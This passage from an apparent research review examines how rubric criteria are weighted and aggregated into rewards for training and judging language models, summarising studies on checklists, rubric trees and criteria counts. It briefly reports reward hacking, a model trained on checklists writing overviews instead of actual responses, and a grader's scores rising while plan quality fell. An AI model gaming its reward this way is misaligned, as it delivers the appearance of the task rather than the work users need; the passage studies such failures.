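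### Equal weights with unequal effects

Even a sum with equal weights may not count the criteria equally. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's gain, Δ, as the judge's average score for responses that meet the criterion minus its average score for responses that don't. Meeting a criterion with weight w changes the average reward by w × Δ, so when weights are equal, a criterion the judge can clearly detect counts for more than one that is ambiguous to the judge.

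Suppose a judge says "yes" to "gives the figures" for 95% of memos that have them and 5% of memos that don't. The gain is 0.9. For "weighs the risks sensibly" and "fits the local market", it says "yes" to 80% of memos that meet the criterion and 50% of those that don't, so each has a gain of 0.3. Memo C meets only the first criterion and memo D meets the other two. D should win by two criteria to one, but the expected difference in reward is

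(0.3 + 0.3 − 0.9) / 3 = −0.1,

which favours C. Fan and colleagues separate such a difference into parts. With the average gain of 0.5 on every criterion, D would lead by 0.5/3, or 0.167. The unequal gains contribute −0.267, which reverses the order. In individual cases there is also a third part, the judge's random error.

Rescaling every criterion so that the gains are equal can make a judge's rankings less accurate. Fan and colleagues tried this on a data set with a correct label for every criterion, using the small model Mistral-7B as the judge. The share of groups of responses that the judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. Rescaling a criterion with a gain of 0.3 means dividing its scores by 0.3, which also more than triples their random error.

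A gentler correction worked better. For each prompt, the researchers sort all the judge's scores into a low and a high cluster and find the median of each. They then raise any score below the lower median to that median and reduce any score above the upper median to that one, so no extreme score can dominate the sum. This raised the share of perfectly ranked groups to 77.2%. Training with the adjusted scores raised a model's score on WritingBench, a writing test, from 43.3 to 52.2, while training with the unmodified scores raised it to 45.8.

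Unequal gains are a scoring error that acts like badly chosen weights. They probably push training towards whatever is easy to verify, since a model judge is likely to score least decisively on the criteria that most need an expert's judgment. Changing the weights by hand may not help. The weights supplied with the data set produced worse rankings than equal weights in four of ten settings and made no difference in two. All these results treat the ranking by number of criteria met as the right one, so they show how faithfully a reward follows its rubric but not whether the rubric follows an expert's verdict.

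### Checklists against reward models

Developers can also train with a reward model based on people's choices. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues compared this with training on checklists that a model had written for 130,000 user requests. A large model, Qwen2.5-72B, scored each response from 0 to 100 on every item, and short programs helped check items such as word counts. The researchers took a weighted average of the scores, used it to pick the better of two responses, and trained a smaller model on the resulting pairs. They repeated the training with two leading reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and with the same large judge giving one overall score.

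| Source of the reward | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Same judge, one overall score | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Checklist | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The checklist was the only reward that improved the model on all of these tests and on a fifth, IFEval. The comparison with the judge's overall score is the most informative, because both rewards used the same judge. The programs don't explain the whole advantage, since the model trained with the checklist still scored 73.8 on FollowBench without them. The checklist may have done better partly because the overall score was too crude. The judge gave 100 both to a correct Spanish translation and to a string of fragments from several languages.

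Which method won depended partly on the test. InFoBench, FollowBench and IFEval measure whether a response meets explicit requirements, which checklists also reward. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval compare responses overall, and Skywork did best on both. In Viswanathan and colleagues' early experiments with checklists, the model learned to write overviews of a response instead of the response itself, so they had to add a holistic item to every checklist. This item, which had the maximum weight, was for whether the response addressed the request without irrelevant material and suited its context.

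The reward models were mostly better than the checklist at predicting which response people would choose. On the harder chat questions in RewardBench, a test of this ability, the reward model Skywork was right 89.9% of the time and the checklist 80.7%. On safety questions, the figures were 93.0% and 71.4%. However, the checklist gave more consistent results in training.

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that labels for separate criteria contain more information than choices between responses. The labels determine which of two responses scores higher on the rubric, and they can't be recovered from a choice alone. This is correct, but the labels give only the choice that the rubric implies, so they don't reduce omission loss.

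Developers can combine criteria with comparisons. In *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a judge looks at how two responses differ, writes criteria for that pair, and compares the responses on each criterion. A formula then combines the results. Models trained this way averaged 71.3 on five tests, compared with 69.4 when the judge scored each response separately and 68.4 with a reward model. Much of the gain came from one test, JudgeMark-v2. Without it, the averages are 75.6, 74.4 and about 74.6 respectively, so scoring responses separately had no advantage over the reward model.

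When the judge writes the criteria also seems to matter. On a newer version of RewardBench, accuracy was 90.7% when the judge wrote the criteria after seeing both responses and 86.2% when it wrote them from the question alone. This fits Sadler's observation that graders often discover an important criterion only while reading the work.

### Experts' opinions of a model trained on rubrics

Few of these experiments asked experts about the trained model, but *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) did so for a model that writes research plans. A language model read published papers and extracted a research goal and ten criteria from each. A copy of the untrained model then graded plans of up to 750 words against those criteria and seven general guidelines. The reward was the share of criteria that a plan met without breaking a guideline.

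Twenty-five machine learning experts compared plans that a model wrote for 100 goals before and after training, with three experts per goal. They gave the trained model's plan the higher overall score 70% of the time. It won 77% of comparisons on meeting the requirements, but only 44% on clarity and 36% on feasibility, because its plans had become more complicated. One of the rubric's seven guidelines already required plans to be efficient in cost and effort, but the grader's scores on it rose steadily while a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, rated the plans as getting worse. The problem was therefore a scoring error, and adding a criterion wouldn't have fixed it.

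The result shows that a rubric can preserve enough of what experts value to improve a model. It doesn't show how much the rubric lost, because the experts compared the trained model only with its untrained version. A reward only has to favour the better responses among those the model currently writes. If most plans ignore the stated requirements, a rubric that checks them will help a great deal, even if it omits what separates a good plan from an excellent one. That omission would start to matter once most plans met the requirements.

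Training results don't measure how much of an expert's judgment a checklist loses either, even when the checklist works better than another reward. In Viswanathan and colleagues' study, the checklist predicted people's choices less well than the reward models did, yet training on it gave more consistent results. A reward can also preserve much of a judgment and still train a model badly because it is noisy or easy to exploit. And when a checklist beats a model judge's overall score, both rewards come from using a model, so the comparison doesn't include an expert's verdict on the responses.

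To measure how much is lost when reward models are trained on sub-scores instead of overall verdicts, researchers would need the same experts to give both for the same responses. They could train one reward model on the verdicts and another on weighted sums of the sub-scores, use each to train a copy of the same starting model, and have new experts compare the two trained models' responses without knowing which model wrote which. A third reward model could learn from a flexible formula that predicts the verdicts from the sub-scores. If it closed most of the gap between the other two, the weighted sum would be the main cause of the loss. If the gap remained, the more likely causes would be missing criteria or errors in the sub-scores.

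## Multi-level rubric trees

A rubric tree divides broad criteria into narrower ones over two or more levels. The overall verdict is the root, and the narrowest criteria are the leaves. For the grocery memo, "financial case" could divide into "costs" and "returns", and "returns" into "gives earnings at the end of year five" and "explains where the growth comes from". If scoring item by item destroys a judgment, trees should do the most harm, because they have the most items. One team gave up on a tree for this reason. Other researchers have found trees useful, but mostly for different purposes.

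### The tree that annotators could not use

Zou and Xu designed their tree for annotating fiction. It had six top-level dimensions, each divided into two or three narrower ones, which made 12 to 18 criteria at the second level. Some of those were divided into two or three again. Annotators had to work through the hierarchy and give scores for every decision point in a story, such as how a character responds to events.

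The scheme failed in practice because no branch was the right place to record a judgment such as "this paragraph does not work as a whole". Zou and Xu think that when annotators picked a branch anyway, their scores distorted the judgment more than they recorded it.

It's hard to know how much weight to give this failure, because Zou and Xu don't report how many annotators took part, how many passages they scored, or how well they agreed. They also had no comparison group that gave only an overall score. The annotators may have been tired, or the definitions of the criteria may have overlapped. The form may also have had no space for an overall verdict, although a judgment about a whole paragraph belongs at the root of the tree. Zou and Xu reject the idea that the tree was too big. They blame the requirement to score every passage on every item of a preset list, however short, but they didn't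 test a short list.

### Questioning the expert instead

*BC Protocol* (Zou and Xu, 2026) replaces the form with a conversation in which a questioner and an expert discuss one decision in a story. The expert gives a judgment, and the questioner listens for steps the expert skipped because they seemed obvious. The most demanding questions change an assumption the expert hasn't mentioned. If a retail executive said that shop managers would never carry out the grocery plan, the questioner might ask whether they would do so with twice the staff. The executive would then have to work out whether the objection was about workload or something else.

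The questioner also decides when to stop. Experts tend to stop explaining once a point feels obvious, but if the questions go on too long, they start to invent reasons. The method relies on the questioner to notice this, which may be difficult because, as Nisbett and Wilson found, people often give plausible reasons that had no influence on their judgment.

Afterwards, the researchers transcribe the recording, split the transcript into single judgments and remove the questions, but keep the expert's hesitations and changes of mind. An hour of conversation produces 10 to 20 explanations. The conversation has no script because Zou and Xu think choosing the right two people matters more than prescribing what they say. This makes the method hard for others to repeat, and the researchers don't yet have a standard way to choose the people.

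A test of the method compared 20 explanations from dialogues with 20 that the same expert had written alone on the same topics. Three model judges scored the explanations from 1 to 5 on five qualities, without being told which method had produced them.

| Quality | Dialogue | Expert writing alone | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness (visible hesitation and self-correction) | 4.80 | 1.30 | < 0.001 |
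| Information density | 3.02 | 4.07 | < 0.001 |
| Completeness of the reasoning | 2.91 | 2.63 | 0.26 |
| Unstated assumptions made explicit | 2.85 | 2.88 | 0.86 |
| Use of "what if" reasoning | 1.50 | 1.20 | 0.10 |

The large difference in naturalness was almost guaranteed, because speech contains hesitations and self-corrections that people edit out when they write. The results for completeness and unstated assumptions matter more, since the questions are meant to bring out steps that experts leave out. The differences on those two qualities were small enough to be chance. Zou and Xu suggest that a questioner with special training would do better.

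The two researchers played the expert and the questioner themselves, so the experiment had only one of each. It also compared dialogue with solo writing, and neither group used a rubric to make its judgments. The judges did use a rubric to evaluate the explanations, giving separate scores on five preset criteria.

### Training a model on the dialogues

Zou and Xu trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on about 100 of these explanations. For each of 20 pairs of literary options, they used the model's probabilities to calculate how much more strongly the context favoured the good option than the bad one. After training, this gap widened by 9.58 on average, from 14.37 to 23.94 (p = 0.041), a change of about half a standard deviation (d = 0.50). On 20 factual pairs, the gap changed by −3.04, which is well within what chance could produce (p = 0.689).

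The p-value for fiction is the lowest of the p-values from seven checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training. The literary gap widened at all seven, by 1.54 to 11.71, so the direction of the effect was consistent within this training run. But only two of the seven p-values were below 0.05, and the tests were one-sided, which roughly halves the p-value compared with the usual two-sided test.

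The contrast between fiction and facts is also weaker than the two p-values suggest. If d is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes, the literary and factual changes differ by 12.6, with a standard error of about 7.1. That is about 1.8 standard errors, slightly less than researchers usually require for statistical significance.

In a further test on passages from published work, training lowered the probability that the model gave to the original next words. The average log probability per token (a word or part of a word) fell by 0.81 for fiction and 0.67 for factual text. Zou and Xu explain that training concentrated the model's probabilities on text like their examples, which could happen even as the model got better at choosing between two options. That may be right, but then this test doesn't support their claim that the model's literary judgment improved.

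Even a large improvement wouldn't show that the tree had lost information, because no model learned from the tree's scores. To compare the formats, the researchers could have one expert judge the same decisions in both, spending equal time on each, and then train one copy of the model on the explanations and another on the tree scores. A third copy trained on the verdicts alone would show whether the expert's reasons helped.

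### Using a tree to find criteria

A model can also build a tree to come up with criteria before anyone judges a response. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether this produces a better rubric than writing a list. They took 1,500 tasks from HealthBench and from RubricBench, which covers fields such as safety, coding and general chat. Experts had already written criteria for every task. A model that saw only the task then wrote its own criteria, either as a list or by dividing "overall response quality" into branches and subdividing those where necessary. Other models checked what share of the experts' criteria the new rubric covered.

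| Model that checked coverage | One list | Repeated lists, averaged | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.2% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 42.1% | 41.1% | 43.9% |

Building a tree takes more requests to the model than writing a list, so Qian and colleagues also had the model write one list for each request the tree had needed. The tree's lead over these repeated lists was only 0.6 points with one checker and 2.8 with the other. But the researchers averaged the results for the repeated lists, and averaging shouldn't increase the expected coverage, so the rise from 52.2% to 56.8% is puzzling. That rise is also much larger than the 0.6-point lead that remained. A fairer comparison would merge the repeated lists and remove duplicates, and the merged list could well cover more than the tree.

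The trees also missed 43% to 56% of the experts' criteria, depending on the checker. Some omissions may not matter, and the trees included other valid criteria that the experts hadn't listed. But if the experts' criteria reflect what they care about, a model that builds a tree from the task alone still leaves much of that out.

Recursive rubric decomposition, a method from Shen and colleagues, shows a model eight sample responses to a prompt before the model proposes criteria. If more than two of the eight responses meet a criterion, the model divides it into narrower ones, because a criterion that many responses meet does little to distinguish them. For example, if five of the eight memos meet "gives financial figures", the model might replace it with "gives earnings at year five" and "shows how debt changes each year".

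One filter then discards any criterion that favours a weaker model's response over a stronger model's, and another discards criteria that repeat existing ones. The process stops after 15 rejected proposals. In the researchers' tests, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

The rubrics were tested on two sets of paired responses. JudgeBench, which is unrelated to the lawyers' JudgmentBench, pairs responses to difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) has about 10,200 choices people made between chatbots' responses. The table shows how often the judge picked the right response.

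| What the judge used | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama, JudgeBench | Llama, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
| Rubric written from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% | 41.5% | 56.7% |
| Rubric written after seeing responses | 66.8% | 64.7% | 56.0% | 65.9% |
| Recursive rubric, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% | 61.1% | 68.2% |
| Recursive rubric, weights adjusted for correlation | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

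The largest gains came from showing sample responses to the rubric's author. For GPT-4o on JudgeBench, this raised accuracy by 23.9 points, while dividing and filtering the criteria added 3.2 and adjusting the weights added 3.3. Across the four columns, dividing and filtering added between 2.3 and 6.5 points. The choice of sample responses mattered more, so a tree seems to depend heavily on which responses its author has read. When the samples came from GPT-4o and a small Llama model instead of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, accuracy with equal weights fell from 70.0% to 54.3%, slightly below the result with no rubric.

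Shen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for dividing criteria. Suppose each of k criteria votes for one of two responses. Let μ be how far a criterion's average vote leans towards the better response, σ² the variance of its errors, and ρ the correlation between the errors of any two criteria. With equal weights, their upper limit on the chance that the total picks the wrong response becomes e^(−Q/2), where

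Q = kμ² / (σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ)).

The limit on errors falls as Q rises. Going from 7 criteria to 20 raises Q by 186% if the errors are uncorrelated, but by only 19% if their correlation, ρ, is 0.3. Criteria with the same parent are likely to have correlated errors, so dividing a criterion adds less information than the number of new leaves suggests. The method therefore needs a filter to remove repetitive criteria and weights that correct for correlation.

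The formula assumes that the new criteria favor the better response as strongly as the old ones, but splitting a criterion can produce weaker ones. For example, "The figures support the recommendation" is probably a better guide to a memo's quality than a criterion about any single figure in it.

### Guiding a judge through a tree

Once a tree exists, a judge can use it to decide where to look. To test this, Qian and colleagues grouped experts' criteria into trees by hand and took responses that met all the criteria. They then made small edits so that a response failed one criterion, several in the same branch, or several in different branches. A model judge succeeded only if it named exactly the criteria that the response failed.

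In one method, the judge checked the leaves as a plain list. In another, called routing, it first picked the branches that seemed to have problems and then checked only their leaves. Routing was less accurate than the list in all six comparisons, by 0.06 to 7.5 points. The largest drop was for faults in several branches, where DeepSeek's accuracy fell from 23.9% to 16.4%.

Routing misses faults when the judge skips a faulty branch, because it never checks that branch's leaves. Suppose a judge notices the problem in 90% of faulty branches. If a response has faults in three branches and the judge's mistakes are independent, the judge opens all three only 73% of the time (0.9³). A judge that glanced at the grocery memo and decided its financial case looked sound would never check the debt limit.

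The judge did better when it checked each leaf and was also given the path from the root to that leaf. For a leaf that says "mentions staff", the path might show whether the criterion is about labour costs or carrying out the plan. This method beat the plain list in all six comparisons, by 0.5 to 4.3 points, though accuracy was below 42% in every case.

To check whether the extra text alone could explain the improvement, Qian and colleagues replaced the middle parts of each path with unrelated categories. The correct paths did better in 11 of 12 comparisons, but never by more than 2 points. So the meaning of the path seems to help a little, and some of the remaining improvement may come from other differences between the prompts.

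### Adding up scores in a tree

A tree can also serve as an aggregation rule. The usual way is to take a weighted average of the leaves in each branch and then a weighted average of the branches. If branch b has weight W_b, and leaf j in that branch has weight w_bj and sub-score s_bj, the total is

sum over branches of W_b × (sum over leaves of w_bj × s_bj) = sum over all leaves of (W_b × w_bj) × s_bj.

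Averaging scores up a rubric tree produces a weighted sum of the leaf scores, where each leaf's overall weight is its weight within its branch times the branch's weight. A tree averaged this way therefore can't represent interactions between criteria any better than a flat list can.

A rubric tree can stop a topic from gaining weight just because someone divided it more finely. Suppose a rubric for a memo has one leaf for the recommendation and four for the figures. If all five leaves have equal weight, a memo with all the figures and no recommendation scores 0.8, and a memo with only the recommendation scores 0.2. If the recommendation and the figures are instead two branches with equal weight, both memos score 0.5. But a board that needs both parts can't use either memo, and giving them low scores requires another rule, such as taking the lowest branch score.

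Qian and colleagues found no benefit from adding up scores through the tree. Using the same judgments on the same leaves, a plain weighted list identified the preferred response 73.2% of the time with one judge and 73.0% with the other, compared with 72.6% and 71.3% for the tree. Adjusting the weights for correlation, which had helped in Shen and colleagues' work, lowered the list's accuracy by 1.0 point with one judge and raised it by 0.3 points with the other.

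Their own method for writing rubrics, ARTS-Hybrid, therefore uses a tree to find criteria but scores the finished leaves as a list. While building the tree, it rates each proposed set of sub-criteria by how well the set separates six sample responses. A response's score on the set is close to its lowest score on any member, rather than a sum. On all six sets of paired responses, the judge was more accurate with the finished rubrics than without a rubric, by 1.2 to 10.1 points. The rubrics made little difference as rewards. A small model's HealthBench score rose from 38.1 to 38.9 when it could reason before answering, and from 34.9 to 35.2 when it couldn't.

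These results don't rule out trees with other aggregation rules. In the experiment on medical rewards, the all-or-nothing groups of criteria were in effect a two-level tree with a rule that includes interactions. They recovered about a third of the loss caused by the weighted sum.

### Learning the weights from people's scores

Researchers can also learn the aggregation rule from human judgments. *HD-Eval* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-4 write a tree of criteria with up to three levels and score texts from 0 to 5 on every criterion at every level. A small neural network then learned to predict people's scores from GPT-4's. The researchers shuffled each criterion's scores to measure how much worse the predictions became, and divided further only the criteria whose shuffling worsened them most.

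The table shows how well the resulting scores correlated with people's scores on texts that the network hadn't seen in training.

| Method | Summaries | Conversations | Sentences written from data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 without a tree | 0.538 | 0.567 | 0.436 |
| One level, learned weights | 0.576 | 0.535 | 0.448 |
| Two levels, learned weights | 0.611 | 0.600 | 0.470 |
| Three levels, learned weights | 0.617 | 0.616 | 0.510 |
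| Three levels, plain average | 0.555 | 0.600 | 0.406 |

The full tree with learned weights did best on all three kinds of text. Much of its advantage over GPT-4 without a tree came from the human scores, which GPT-4 didn't have. With a plain average, the three-level tree was slightly better than no tree on summaries and conversations but worse on sentences written from data. The third level added very little for summaries. A weighted sum with learned weights reached 0.583, 0.599 and 0.512, so the network's ability to represent interactions added at most 0.034.

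The human raters in this experiment scored separate qualities, such as coherence and fluency, and the figures for summaries and conversations are averages over four of these qualities. The results therefore show that a tree can help predict fairly broad sub-scores, but not how well it would predict a single verdict on the whole text.

The learned weights also tied some criteria to more than one score, whereas each leaf in a tree has only one parent. Criteria about factual accuracy and richness of content were important for predicting all four human scores for conversations, including naturalness. The human scores may have overlapped in this way because of a halo effect, or because accurate, detailed replies really are better in several ways.

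Zou and Xu compare giving up their tree to a change in speech recognition in the 1970s and 1980s, when Frederick Jelinek's team at IBM replaced handwritten rules about language with statistics learned from data. HD-Eval suggests that developers can make part of this change and keep their trees if they write the criteria in advance and learn each one's weight from people. But Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Transforming User-Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators with an Integrated LLM-AHP System*, warn that models' scores often bunch in the middle of the scale, which can make a useful criterion look unimportant when weights are learned. They add that a learned formula needs retraining when conditions change.

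### From a verdict back to a branch

A model judge starts with a criterion, such as "gives earnings at the end of year five", and looks for it in the memo. Zou and Xu's annotators sometimes started with a verdict and had to find the criterion that explained it. Qian and colleagues, Shen and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues didn't test this task, and models did all the scoring along their trees. Their results therefore don't contradict the annotators' experience, and that experience is no reason to stop using trees to find criteria or to help a model judge understand them.

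A verdict that concerns only one leaf is easy to assign to a branch. If it concerns how two criteria fit together, it belongs at the lowest node that covers both. In the grocery memo, a mismatch between costs and returns belongs under "financial case". But if a character's reaction clashes with the tone of a story, and character and tone are separate top-level branches, the verdict belongs at the root.

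Most pairs of criteria in a tree like Zou and Xu's have this problem. Six branches with three criteria each contain 153 pairs, and 135 of them (88%) are in different branches. With two criteria per branch, the share is 91%. Not every pair interacts, and a careful designer can put interacting criteria in the same branch. That may work for a business memo, but it would be much harder for fiction if, as Zou and Xu argue, character, plot, tone and theme all constrain one another.

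Annotators could avoid forced choices if the form accepted a verdict at any level. They could record "does not work as a whole" at the root and score only the leaves they had an opinion about. If most passages received only a root verdict, though, the tree would take a lot of work to build and yield little more than holistic judgments.

The dialogues that replaced the tree also use a short preset list, but only as a guide. According to Zou and Xu, the questioner keeps in mind what the author intends, what readers expect and what would happen in real life. If the expert discusses one of these but skips another, the questioner asks about the one skipped. The expert never has to score the three separately. The list prompts questions much as the branches of a tree prompt a model to write criteria it would otherwise have left out.

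## Whether fewer criteria reduce the loss

Zou and Xu argue that shortening the list of criteria does not remove the distortion that a large tree of criteria can cause. In their view, cutting the list to three "only hides it better". They blame any procedure that fixes a set of dimensions in advance and makes the expert report on each one for every sample, whether there are 30 dimensions, 5 or 3.

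Zou and Xu argue this from the product formula, not from an experiment, and they decline to run a related experiment. They claim that their training explanations must together cover the author's intentions, readers' expectations and real life. An obvious test is to remove the explanations that cover one of these, retrain the model and see whether it gets worse. They decline because they think sorting holistic judgments by dimension repeats the mistake they are criticising, and because literary theory already supports the claim. The first reason is weak, because they already record which of the three each explanation touches, and removing whole explanations wouldn't require an expert to divide a judgment. Even so, the experiment would show what training data should cover, not how long a rubric should be.

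### What an extra sub-score can do

Let V be the holistic verdict, S the sub-scores already recorded and N a new one. By the chain rule,

I(V; S, N) = I(V; S) + I(V; N | S).

The last term can't be negative, so an accurately recorded extra sub-score never lowers the information about the verdict. Dropping N raises the omission loss by I(V; N | S). This increase is zero if N repeats other criteria, and 0.5 bits if N is the figures in a memo that needs both figures and a recommendation. It can be large even if N looks useless by itself. For example, the colour of the wine alone carries no information about the verdict on a meal, but dropping it loses the full bit.

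Using fewer criteria can preserve more of the expert's judgment only by fixing some other problem with the scoring. Raters may score the remaining criteria more carefully or get less tired. The formula that combines the scores may also stop counting one quality twice or giving trivial criteria too much weight.

Bad weights can do a lot of damage. Suppose one sub-score has a correlation of 0.8 with the verdict. A developer adds an irrelevant criterion with the same variance and the same weight, uncorrelated with both. The total varies √2 times as much as before without following the verdict any more closely, so its correlation with the verdict falls to

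0.8 / √2 = 0.57.

The share of variation explained halves, from 64% to 32%. Three irrelevant criteria would lower the correlation to 0.40. When there is only one, deleting it or giving it a weight of zero restores the correlation to 0.8, and giving it a quarter of the other criterion's weight raises it to 0.78. The loss is therefore all aggregation loss, since changing the weights can reverse it.

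Adding a relevant criterion can make an equally weighted total worse. If the first criterion has a correlation of 0.8 with the verdict, and the new one has a correlation of r with the verdict and none with the first, the total's correlation with the verdict is (0.8 + r)/√2. This is above 0.8 only if r is above 0.33. Adding a criterion with r = 0.2 lowers the correlation to 0.71, but with the best weights it would raise the correlation to 0.82.

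### Merging criteria instead of deleting them

A developer can also shorten a list by merging narrow criteria into broader ones. An expert who scores a broad criterion directly can consider how its parts fit together, so the score can reflect some interactions that a sum of narrower scores would miss. Averaging two existing sub-scores doesn't have this benefit because it can't add information.

If 18 narrow criteria are merged evenly into six broad ones, only 12% of the pairs of narrow criteria fall within the same broad one. Three broad criteria contain 29% of the pairs, and two contain 47%. A single criterion contains them all, but it is the holistic judgment of overall quality. If every pair is equally likely to interact, the loss should shrink gradually as the criteria get broader. Zou and Xu are right that three criteria still miss many interactions, but that doesn't mean three are no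 better than 30.

However, broader criteria are harder to audit, and merging criteria can make a rubric look better than it is. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) deliberately damaged good rubrics by merging unrelated requirements, and their measure of how relevant the criteria were to the task went up.

### Experiments with human raters

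Most experiments on the number of criteria measure how well raters agree. In *Asking for Less and Getting More* (2018), 23 people rated performances on six dimensions at once, and 64 others rated the same performances on two of the six. The researchers then randomly grouped the people who had rated two dimensions so that each group covered all six, which produced 21 full sets of scores. The people who rated all six at once gave less reliable scores and less varied feedback, and were more likely to ignore some dimensions.

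Both sets of scores covered all six dimensions, so this result supports dividing a rubric among raters rather than shortening it. Some of the extra reliability may also come from using three raters for each full set of scores instead of one.

*Optimizing assessors' mental workload in rater-based assessment*, a review, describes a 2016 experiment in which experienced assessors watched recorded clinical encounters and rated them on either two or seven dimensions. Those who rated two dimensions agreed more closely. In interviews, assessors said they managed the workload by prioritising and simplifying, so some of the seven scores may have received little thought. But assessors can agree more closely on two dimensions even if those two leave out more of what they thought about the encounter.

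For *Number of Assessment Center Dimensions as a Determinant of Assessor Accuracy*, Gaugler and Thornton (1989) trained 131 students to assess people acting as candidates in a simulated assessment centre, a set of exercises that employers use to evaluate staff. The students rated the candidates on 3, 6 or 9 dimensions. The number of dimensions made a significant difference to some of their judgments but not to others.

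Raters may also use fewer dimensions than the form lists. Factor analysis can test this by checking whether a few underlying dimensions explain the correlations between scores. Sagie and Magnezy, in *Assessor type, number of distinguishable dimension categories, and assessment centre construct validity*, found that psychologists' ratings reflected all the preset dimensions, but managers' ratings required a different model. Dewberry (2024), in *Assessment centers do not measure competencies*, argues that assessment centre ratings don't reliably measure separate competencies.

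Deleting some dimensions loses little if raters don't distinguish them. In HelpSteer, for instance, correctness alone predicted helpfulness almost as well as correctness combined with the other three attributes. But scores can overlap because of a halo effect or because the criteria mean the same thing. If the cause is a halo effect, a shorter form wouldn't recover the distinctions that raters failed to record.

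### Experiments with model judges

For model judges, the effect of a longer list of criteria seems to depend on how the judge uses it. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), a model writes candidate rubrics from pairs of images, and a judge uses them to predict which of two images people prefer. The judge's accuracy rose from 67.2% without a rubric to 69.8% with 1 candidate per pair, 70.2% with 5, 72.1% with 10 and 74.4% with 20.

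The judge used the whole rubric to give one verdict, so there was no sum for weak criteria to dilute. The researchers also organised the candidates into a single structured list, which may not have grown in proportion to their number. The content of the rubrics mattered more than the number of candidates. With five candidates, accuracy rose from 70.2% to 85.0% when the model that wrote the rubrics was also given examples of people's preferences with reasons.

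Missing criteria affect a sum more. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) tests how many criteria a judge can skip while keeping a correlation of 0.95 with the rewards from the full rubric. The rewards measured how each response compared with others to the same prompt. The judge could skip only 9.0% of the criteria if it skipped them at random. If it kept the most informative ones, it could skip 19.6%, which would be about two criteria out of 11.

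If the criteria are uncorrelated and count equally, skipping a share f of them leaves a correlation of √(1 − f) with the full total. A correlation of 0.95 therefore allows 9.75% of the criteria to be skipped. The observed 9.0% is close to this, which suggests that the criteria overlapped little. They could still have overlapped somewhat if they counted unequally, because skipping a heavily weighted criterion lowers the correlation more.

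Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, found much more redundancy. They randomly deleted a few criteria from the training rubrics, most of which had at least seven, and retrained a reward model. Its accuracy fell by at most 0.42 percentage points from 95.65%. But this model read the responses along with the rubric, so it could still detect a fault that a deleted criterion had covered, which a total of the remaining sub-scores can't reflect.

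Shen and colleagues provide some evidence that extra criteria reduce accuracy because of how the formula combines their scores. When they let their recursive method search longer by raising the limit on rejected proposals from 15 to 20, accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 70.0% to 66.3% with equal weights, but only from 73.3% to 73.1% with weights adjusted for correlation. The evidence is weak because a fall of 3.7 points is only 13 of the 350 pairs, and the equal-weight results also fluctuated at lower limits.

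Longer rubrics may also be harder for a judge to apply. According to *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), Huynh and colleagues found that more complex rubrics reduced agreement between model judges and people. But a rubric can be complex because of its wording as well as its number of criteria.

### Removing criteria or reweighting them

If bad weights are the problem, developers can change them and keep every criterion. In *Not All Criteria Matter*, Yang and colleagues used a model to pick the more important criterion in each pair for the prompt, then used a formula to turn these choices into weights. Every method they tested used the same criteria and sub-scores. The new weights predicted preferences better than equal weights on all six benchmarks, by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points. These gains may be slightly overstated because the researchers chose two settings separately for each benchmark.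 The method is also slow for long lists, since a rubric with 11 criteria needs 110 requests before any revisions.

Deleting criteria takes less work, but developers need a good rule for choosing which ones to delete. Roy and colleagues' rule for removing criteria like length would also remove the colour of the wine, because testing criteria one at a time can't detect one that matters only in combination with others.

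Another rule is to delete the criteria that judges score least consistently. Rao and Callison-Burch compared two model judges on 2,793 decisions about research reports. On average, the judges agreed least on the criteria with the lowest weight (a kappa of 0.477, compared with 0.566 and 0.532 for the two higher weights). But for the best system's reports, the kappa on the core criteria was only 0.314. Deleting criteria that judges disagree about could therefore remove the ones that matter most for strong work.

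Deleting the criteria with the lowest weights can also remove important ones. Aich and colleagues found that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics tended to give more weight to requirements that a panel considered less essential. GPT-5.5 simulated the panel of five experts, so some of these cases may reflect the model's mistakes rather than the rubric writers'.

### Grant review with three factors instead of five criteria

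The US National Institutes of Health's (NIH) *Simplified Peer Review Framework* shortened the rubric for most research grant proposals due from 25 January 2025. Reviewers previously scored five criteria. They now score the importance of the research, which combines significance and innovation, and its rigour and feasibility, which covers approach. They no longer score investigators and environment, and only say whether the expertise and resources are sufficient. NIH wanted to make reviewing simpler and reduce the influence of applicants' reputations.

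Reviewers still give a separate overall impact score, so no formula replaces their holistic judgment. In *Recent Developments in NIH Peer Review*, Jacobson (2026) presented regressions that predict reviewers' overall scores from their other scores, using about 31,000 sets of scores from before the change and about as many from after it. Each coefficient shows how many standard deviations the overall score moves when one other score moves by one standard deviation and the rest stay the same.

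| Five criteria | Coefficient | Three factors | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significance | 0.253 | Importance of the research | 0.464 |
| Innovation | 0.090 | (included in importance) | – |
| Approach | 0.654 | Rigour and feasibility | 0.558 |
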